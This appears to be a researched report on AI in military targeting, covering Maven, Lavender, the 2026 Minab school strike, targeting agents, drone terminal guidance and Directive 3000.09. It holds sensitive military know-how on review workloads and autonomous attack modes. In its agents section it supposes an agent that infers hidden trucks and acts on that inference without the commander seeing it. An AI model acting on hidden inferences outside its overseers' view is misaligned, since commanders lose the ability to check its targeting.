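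Whether faster software weakens human review depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, an hour's work on a target includes less than two minutes of analysis. If software took over all the gathering, an analyst could study each target for a full hour, or handle 33 targets an hour, analysing each for as long as before. The second option would make the force much faster without making any individual decision more careless, but any weakness in the analysis would affect 33 times as many targets.

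### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used a system called the Gospel (Habsora) in Gaza to propose places to attack, such as buildings and tunnels. It has also used Lavender, which critics say proposes people to attack.

Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the first of these systems produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Israel attacked about half of them. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the other half, because the air force may have run out of time or had better uses for its bombs.

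Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants and searched for people with similar features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

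Abraham's sources said the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent correct, and then allowed officers to treat the output as an order without examining why the machine had chosen each person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The reasoning was that the militant groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name had to be a mistake.

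If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The 20-second check could remove the women among them but none of the men. The officers described errors such as listing a man who had the same name as a militant or who had acquired a militant's old phone. Spending several minutes on the same check would not have caught these errors. A reviewer needed different evidence, such as a recording of the person's voice or a source who knew him.

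The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the military may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Part of the dispute is about the difference between procedure and practice. The rules may have required an independent examination that some officers skipped, and the officers' descriptions may be accurate for a few weeks in late 2023 but not for the whole war. The accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile, because a database that only cross-references sources would not produce a score. Six officers described the same system in similar detail, which is substantial evidence, but they were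 anonymous, and no outside body has examined the software or its records.

Errors about places are easier for a reviewer to catch than errors about people. A recent photograph may show that a building has become a school, but it cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group. A score for a person therefore needs a more demanding check than a label on a building, and the officers said the scores received almost no checking.

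### The strike on the school at Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 am on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises Bloomberg's account.

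The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 some American analysts recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database military planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

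Before the war, the Trump administration wanted a large first strike carried out quickly, which left the military less time to finalise its targets. Staff entered the school's site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to Albergotti's sources, people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could request a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

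The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images from that time should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission published the only official findings so far. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports its finding that the United States had acted recklessly,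 knowing there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The US State Department rejected the report as the work of a biased body.

The mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the Bloomberg account. The two explanations are compatible, since the outdated label may have made the intelligence easier to believe. A report of a commander at an IRGC facility sounds plausible, whereas the same report about a school should raise questions.

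Death tolls vary, and there has been no final count.

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| O'Connor, in Newsweek | 156, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg, as NDTV summarises it | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| UN mission | 156, by subtraction |
| Michigan Public | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 |

The mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The two highest American figures, from Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), date from March. Later figures are mostly lower, as often happens once investigators have had time to compare lists of names.

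The American government has come close to accepting responsibility but has not done so. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day, President Trump told Fox News he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been effectively complete for months.

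### AI's part in the Minab strike

The first reports disagreed about AI's role. The Decoder repeats a report that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is suspiciously close to the total number of targets struck, and it is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's finding that fixed sites like Minab came from lists that people had compiled over decades. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause of the strike on the school. According to Gizmodo, they said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and told CENTCOM.

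Albergotti's sources put the blame entirely on people. They said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and failed to record public information about the school, and that software might have caught both. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. It is not known why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that others were responsible for the data in the system and for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake.

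These accounts are mostly consistent. In all of them, the wrong label existed before anyone used Maven, and none shows that AI picked out the school on its own. Palantir's statement describes the product fairly, since a platform that displays a database's classification is working as designed even when the classification is wrong. But it does not address the officials' point about what users believed. If reviewers thought the software would warn them about old data, the lack of a warning reassured them even though it was no evidence that the data was current. The crew that shot down the Tornado made a similar mistake when they read meaning into the lack of a transponder signal.

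Later events partly support the officials. According to The Yeshiva World, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help to judge whether a building is civilian, though it still cannot correct the main databases. If these functions are new, reviewers could not have relied on them in February.

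Chennamkulath (2026) points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that some details depend on officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. Those officials may have reasons to blame a contractor's software or a rival agency. If the report is ever published, it should show who reviewed the target, what they saw on the screen and how long they spent on the review.

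### Whether approval makes the software acceptable

The Pentagon defends such software by saying that people approve every strike. In June 2026 it told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV republished, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is correct as a matter of classification, because Directive 3000.09 does not count such software as a weapon.

Human approval of a strike keeps the software outside the rules on autonomous weapons, but it does not remove the attacker's duty under the law of war to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The UN mission found that the United States had failed in that duty at Minab, and its finding did not depend on whether a person or a machine had proposed the target.

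Critics argue that with enough targets, signing off on each one becomes a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. He gave no figures, and the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets in Iran. A rough calculation shows how much the review time per target depends on that number, assuming that half of the staff are on duty at any moment, that they only review targets, and that one person reviews each target.

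| Review staff | Targets | Period | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 48 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 13,000 | 30 days | 33 minutes |
| 200 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The first row uses the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell, and the last row uses the size of the cell in Iraq in 2003. If an analyst, a lawyer and a planner each had to look at every target, they would split the 14 minutes and have less than five each. A single commander who worked for the full 24 hours and approved all 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each.

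If it takes 30 minutes to compare a site's old and new satellite images and search for it online, the 20-person cell could check 480 of the 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking all of them would take 500 hours of work, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. This would cost very little compared with 1,000 air strikes, so the number of targets is a poor excuse for failing to check them in a campaign planned in advance.

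By the alleged figures, Lavender listed 37,000 people and each review took 20 seconds, which comes to about 206 hours in total. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 eight-hour shifts. An army would have needed a large new staff to act on the whole list within weeks. Otherwise, it would have had to shorten the list considerably.

Minab also weakens the claim that speed alone makes human approval a formality. The site had been on American lists for years. The government chose to rush at the end, and Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as a response under attack. Even with a whole day, a reviewer who checked only the main database would still have seen the site listed as an IRGC facility. The review lacked the analysts' note from 2019, a recent image, or someone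 whose job was to look for civilians.

In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, shortly before the war. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut its specialists in this work by about 90 per cent, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site.

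Both claims are therefore too general. Slow approval can still be worthless if the reviewer sees only the information that produced the mistake, and fast approval can be useful if there are enough reviewers with other sources. The critics have a stronger case when they say that faster software makes it tempting to do without those reviewers, since Maven's best-known achievement is allowing 20 people to do the work of 2,000.

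Measuring how often reviewers reject targets can help show whether approval is nominal in a particular command. Trainers could slip known errors, such as a hospital still labelled as a military site, into a target list and count how many the reviewers catch. If the software is wrong about one target in ten and reviewers reject one in a hundred, at least nine-tenths of the errors get through. No armed force is known to publish such figures. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

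### AI agents in targeting

The next step is AI agents, which carry out several stages of the work by themselves. An agent built on a large language model breaks a goal into smaller tasks, completes them with tools such as databases and sensors, and uses the results to choose its next step. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as Davidovic notes. In June the Pentagon announced a network of agents for targeting and other tasks, and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every decision. Palantir already offers Maven users interactive assistants through a tool called Agent Studio.

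Davidovic identifies four features that make agents both useful for this work and hard to supervise. Agents take the initiative, interpret ambiguous data, set their own intermediate goals and remember earlier results. Suppose a drone's camera shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request covers more than four trucks. Older software might display the reading with the highest confidence. An agent could infer that some of the trucks are hidden and send another drone to look for them. The inference may be right, but a commander who sees only the final map will not know that the agent made it.

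Agents could also do some of the checking that people failed to do at Minab. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for human review. An agent could run that comparison on 1,000 sites overnight and show the reviewer the evidence against striking each one.

The benefit depends on how people respond. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 20 are civilian buildings with outdated military labels. If reviewers working alone catch half of these errors, ten get through. If an agent first catches 80 per cent of them, four remain, and the reviewers reduce that to two. If the reviewers come to trust the agent and stop checking, all four get through, which is still fewer than ten. But if commanders use the time saved to attack 5,000 targets with the same share of bad records, and nobody checks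 after the agent, 20 get through, twice as many as with reviewers alone on the original list.

The 80 per cent figure is also too high for an agent that reads only the military's own databases, which would have found the site at Minab listed as an IRGC facility, just as the reviewers did.

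## Attack drones that choose their own targets

Maven proposes a target, and a separate weapon attacks it once a commander approves. A small attack drone carries the camera, recognition software and warhead in one machine, while its operator may be many kilometres away, connected by radio. The enemy tries to jam this radio link. When the link fails, the drone either abandons the attack or continues without the operator.

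### Navigation, terminal guidance and search

People call many drones autonomous that can do quite different things without an operator.

Some attack drones can navigate by themselves but cannot choose a target. People set the target's location before launch. Where the enemy jams satellite navigation, some Ukrainian drones find their way by matching camera images against stored satellite maps. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this in a Business Insider interview, relayed in the Bulgarian news report *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (Dnes.bg).

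With terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the video feed and locks the drone on to it, and software steers the rest of the way. This covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The drone's computer stores the outline, colour and texture of the target, compares each new video frame with that record, and corrects course to keep the target in the centre of the picture, according to VPK.name's *Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ*, a Russian summary of a British report. This tracking needs no radio link, so the drone can finish the attack after losing contact.

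If the link is lost, however, the operator can't call off the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover 1,000 metres and four seconds to cover 100. In 40 seconds a soldier may surrender or a civilian car may stop beside the target, but the drone will continue its attack.

In autonomous search, a person sets an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks whatever it finds there that matches. The Harpy has long searched this way for radar signals, and newer designs use cameras to look for vehicles or people. Under the American definitions, a drone that an operator has locked on to a target is semi-autonomous, even if it later loses contact with the operator, while one that searches for its own target is autonomous.

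The danger to civilians from a drone that searches for its own targets depends heavily on what else is in the area. If its software labels 95 per cent of both military and civilian trucks correctly, and only two of the 100 trucks in an area are military, as might be the case in a town 20 km behind the front, it will on average mark 1.9 military trucks and 4.9 civilian ones as targets. About 72 per cent of its possible targets are then civilian. If 98 of the trucks are military, as they might be close to the front, the civilian share falls to about 0.1 per cent.

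### Kargu-2 in Libya

The most cited case of autonomous search comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-backed Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's troops and supply convoys as they retreated.

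The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

Journalists found the passage two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by reporting that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added that this would be a first "if confirmed".

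The panel did not identify any occasion on which a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. Its use of "or" leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks, and its phrase "remotely engaged" could also describe a drone under an operator's control. The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces for law students an article in The Verge that quotes the panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the panel's report the "casualties" are Pantsir S-1 air defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* points out that the panel also took no position on whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

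The panel had better evidence that the weapon was in Libya than of how anyone used it. Its table of embargo violations dates the identification of Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020, two months into the offensive, and its annex on the weapon is a one-page infographic. The French defence site Theatrum Belli notes that war and the pandemic forced the panel to work mostly remotely, using testimony and social media. It is hard to see how anyone could have established that the drones were flying without an operator unless they had equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

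STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had earlier advertised that the drone used machine learning against targets including vehicles and people. The company had a commercial reason to advertise this and legal and diplomatic reasons to deny the attack, so both statements are weak evidence.

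*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out two possibilities for the drones used in Libya. If they could tell many kinds of target apart and carry out every step of an attack, they would be autonomous weapons under most definitions. If they only locked on to an object and tracked it, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. An observer on the ground could not have told the difference, because a drone looks the same in both modes. UNIDIR thought the drones' capabilities probably lay somewhere between the two.

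Autonomous attacks in Libya are therefore possible but unproven. The panel's table also lists a Harpy, identified in April 2020, and nobody disputes that the Harpy can search for radars by itself. If someone launched it in that mode, they used an autonomous weapon in Libya, though one of a type that dates from the 1980s.

### Why jamming automates the last step

Armies usually place jammers near the troops and vehicles they protect, so a drone is most likely to lose its link towards the end of its flight, when it needs the most precise steering. The Hornet, a medium-range drone that Perennial Autonomy makes and Ukraine flies, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Zhluktenko says steep dives and hard turns can also break this link.

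Designers let drones continue an attack after losing contact. An armed force could program them to abort instead, much as Trophy shuts down on an unmanned vehicle whose link fails, but then a cheap jammer would be a complete defence against them. Without an instruction from its operator, a drone locked onto a target hits it, while a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode holds fire.

Drones can resist jamming without choosing their own targets. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect and which lets the operator steer until impact. However, the cable limits range, and War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures are already in development. It predicts that AI targeting will be the next phase.

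Terminal guidance works only if the operator sees the target before the link fails. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises research by CSIS, reports that automatic recognition used to work at about 300 metres and now averages one kilometre in combat, with two kilometres possible in good conditions. If a jammer cuts the link one kilometre from the target, the operator may just have time to lock on. At five kilometres the target is still too far away to lock on to, so a drone without a cable must search by itself or be wasted. Stronger jamming therefore creates demand for autonomous search as well as terminal guidance.

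An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news article from September 2026, describes a drone that the operator guides to the right area. If contact is lost, the drone looks for the target and identifies it. The expert considers full autonomy much riskier, because a drone that flies 200 km alone might develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

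### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Ukraine usually adds terminal guidance to existing drones with a small module, which may consist of a camera and a chip (CSIS, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*). One version costs $50 to $100. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

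The higher hit rate greatly reduces cost. At 10 to 20 per cent, an army needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70 to 80 per cent it needs fewer than 1.5. CSIS similarly estimates that an army needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

Bondar's figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled comparison. They may be too high, because manufacturers want to sell modules and crews may save their best drones for the easiest targets. The improvement is probably real and large, but its exact size is uncertain.

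Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, have since run a more formal test of modules from seven companies against moving ground targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away, and hit the target while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Six of the seven teams passed, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

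The test had too few attempts to measure a hit rate precisely. A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass about 84 per cent of the time. Of seven modules with the higher hit rate, about six would pass on average, so the result is consistent with Bondar's range but does not confirm it.

Both sets of figures measure how often a drone reaches the object it is locked on to, not how often that object was a legitimate target. The Army's claims for Patriot after 1991 had the same gap. The modules also help an army short of skilled pilots, because recruits don't have to master precision flying, but those recruits still need training in which vehicles not to attack.

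It is hard to say how common the technology is. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the two million or so it produced that year. Brave1 says hits using AI terminal guidance rose tenfold during 2026, but gives no starting number.

### Where operators still choose the target

In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar found that AI improved particular functions, such as recognition and navigation, but did not carry out the whole process from finding a target to attacking it. Bondar told GZERO Media for its article *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine did not have "killer robots" on the battlefield yet. Even spectacular operations may involve little autonomy. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots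 had captured a Russian position without infantry. CSIS had examined a similar attack in December 2024 and found that people steered the robots by remote control.

More recent accounts mostly agree. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that people still largely choose the targets. In RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація*, from October, an arms industry association says that for most combat systems, a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire. Some systems may be exceptions, and Ukraine uses more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision against enemy targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* discusses Zelensky's warning that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months.

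Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is difficult to classify. Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft. By Ukraine's account, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and routes in advance. If they had also chosen the particular aircraft, the drones were using terminal guidance to reach targets already selected. If a drone could attack any bomber it recognised, it was searching for its own target, though within a very small area where almost everything was military.

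AI is also changing what operators decide when they remain in the loop. In *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, a user praises AI that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it before the pilot has seen it. Approving that square is a different task from finding a vehicle by eye. It resembles an analyst's task of checking Maven's yellow boxes and carries the same risk of automation bias, but the pilot is working from a moving camera and has only seconds to look.

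Reliable evidence about Russia is much scarcer. Кузаков (2026), in *Добре, що є штучний інтелект*, reports that both armies use AI-enabled weapons, but there is no public record of how often Russian operators confirm targets.

| What the drone does alone | Who picks the target | Evidence of use in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to a chosen place | A person, before launch | Strong: Ukrainian soldiers and officials describe it |
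| Follows a locked target after losing its link | A person, during the flight | Strong: interviews, soldiers' accounts and rising official figures |
| Searches an area by camera and attacks | The drone | Weak: the disputed Libyan case and general statements about Ukraine |

### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones to shoot down Russian drones. The operator locks on to an incoming Shahed, and the interceptor then flies to it without further help. RBC-Ukraine reports that this helps the interceptor cope with bad weather, jamming and human error.

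Automatic guidance is more valuable against faster targets. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 km an hour moves about 35 metres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, and delay in the video link adds to the error. Ukraine was destroying 55 per cent of Russia's jet drones by September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), but that figure does not show how many of the kills involved automatic guidance. Zelensky said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

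Automatic gun turrets that track drones work much like the land-based Phalanx guns that protect bases, and their safety likewise depends on what else flies within range and where the bullets land. There is little good public evidence on how often Ukrainian turrets fire without approval.

Critics of autonomous weapons object more to drones that hunt soldiers than to these defences. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the ethical concerns "especially acute" when autonomous weapons target people directly. The law of war forbids attacking soldiers who surrender or are wounded, so a weapon aimed at soldiers would have to recognise a raised hand or an injury as well as a uniform. A weapon aimed at drones does not need to make these checks, because drones have nobody on board. A civilian might also look like a soldier on camera, whereas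 few civilian objects look like a Shahed flying towards a power station.

The argument for letting interceptors fire automatically at unmanned targets is strongest in Ukraine, which has closed its airspace to airliners. If an interceptor attacks a friendly drone there by mistake, its own side loses some equipment. Near an ordinary city, the same interceptor would share the sky with light aircraft and helicopters, and a mistake could kill the people in them. Automatic fire at unmanned targets is acceptable only if the system can reliably tell that they are unmanned.

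### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has tried for several years to buy cheap drones in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's deputy head, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of expendable autonomous vehicles within two years to counter China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials promised people would always be in control, but outside experts expected faster machines and drone swarms to reduce people to supervisors.

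A larger reorganisation began on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that the military buys equipment too slowly to keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Project Agincourt, a Pentagon team led by Owen West, has a year to set up the command. A memorandum of 30 November gives the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

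| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers over buying and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for initial operations |

Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review say the president can already create one and notify Congress within 60 days, as President Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The lawyers' reading is more specific and has a precedent. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the command may need a new law to get its own budget and buying powers. A Senate defence bill proposes a similar command with more limited powers. According to the November memorandum, Hegseth can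 delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

Almost all of this concerns buying and organisation. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. Mick Ryan (2026) notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command would support the regional commands, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East. Those commands would still run the wars. The published plans do not change who must approve an attack, which depends on Directive 3000.09 and each commander's rules of engagement.

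Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. "Fires" is the Army's word for artillery and missiles, so the term could mean either a driverless launcher that shoots only on a soldier's order or a weapon that picks its own targets.

Buying decisions can still affect human control indirectly. In an October letter, West and his deputy promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems survive, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. If evaluators mainly count hits under jamming, drones that can attack without a link will score higher than those that wait for an operator. Counting wrong targets as well would show how many mistaken strikes came with the extra hits, but the letter does not include such a measure.

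Hegseth wants hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026 and eventually millions, according to Kurir's *Projekat "Azenkur"* (2026), though many of these need not be autonomous. With that many drones, commanders will want each operator to control several. Suppose ten drones find possible targets at once and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. The operator finishes the last check after two and a half minutes, by which time that drone has flown 3.75 km at 25 metres a second, or circled within range of enemy guns. The commander can then add operators, accept the delay or let the drones decide.

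## Rules on where a human must decide, 2012 to 2026

An American commander may let drones choose their own targets only if senior officials have approved the weapon for that use. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 describes how those officials decide. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. Governments have spent years discussing an international treaty at the United Nations, and at least one AI company has tried to set its own limits by contract.

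### How a weapon gets approval

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), starts by requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of its other requirements concern what developers must show before the military can use a weapon.

If the Army wants a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds, three officials review the proposal before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They must verify seven points, including that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each attack within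 a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If the drone cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input before continuing.

The developers then test the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The operator's controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself.

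A second review takes place before the drone enters service. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research among the reviewers, who now look at results instead of plans. They check that tests have shown the training and controls to be adequate, that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended, and that lawyers have completed their own review.

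An approval covers a particular use. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt trucks in towns instead of tanks in open desert, it would need both reviews again, because the targets and surroundings would be substantially different. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews. According to a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the Pentagon is required by law to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why.

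The directive asks developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. They would also have to decide how to measure errors, since Patriot's error rate in 2003 was far higher as a share of its engagements than as a share of coalition sorties.

### Weapons exempt from senior review

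Many weapons do not need the two senior reviews. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no autonomous mode. Supervised automatic weapons are exempt when they defend crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, or bases with people on them, against attacks that are urgent or involve too many weapons to handle at once. This exemption applies only if they engage materiel (military equipment) and not people. Phalanx and Trophy are weapons of this kind. Jammers and other non-lethal weapons aimed at equipment are also exempt.

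In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This is harder to justify than letting a crewed ship's gun fire automatically, because no crew would die if an uncrewed boat sank. The exemption is also not limited to urgent or mass attacks, as the one for crewed ships is. An uncrewed patrol boat could therefore fire automatically at small boats that its software classified as hostile, even though small boats usually have people aboard.

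Exempt weapons must still meet the standard of human judgement and go through testing and legal review. They avoid only the extra scrutiny by officials outside the service that wants to buy them.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service writes that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, despite a number of news reports to the contrary. In a note on the dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the standard of human judgement requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy tanks are there and launches a drone to search for them has exercised judgement, even if nobody sees the drone's target before it attacks.

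The wording is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels", as Human Rights Watch and the Arms Control Association both complained in 2023. There is a case for leaving the term undefined, because the right amount of human involvement for Phalanx, which has seconds to react, would be far too little for a drone that circles for hours. But the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders cannot check their decisions. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon, and there is no public record of whether it has ever rejected one.

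The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the new version of the directive "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, gained a flowchart and a working group to guide developers, and imposed no major new limits. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) mostly supports this, but some changes affect weapons discussed earlier.

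| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
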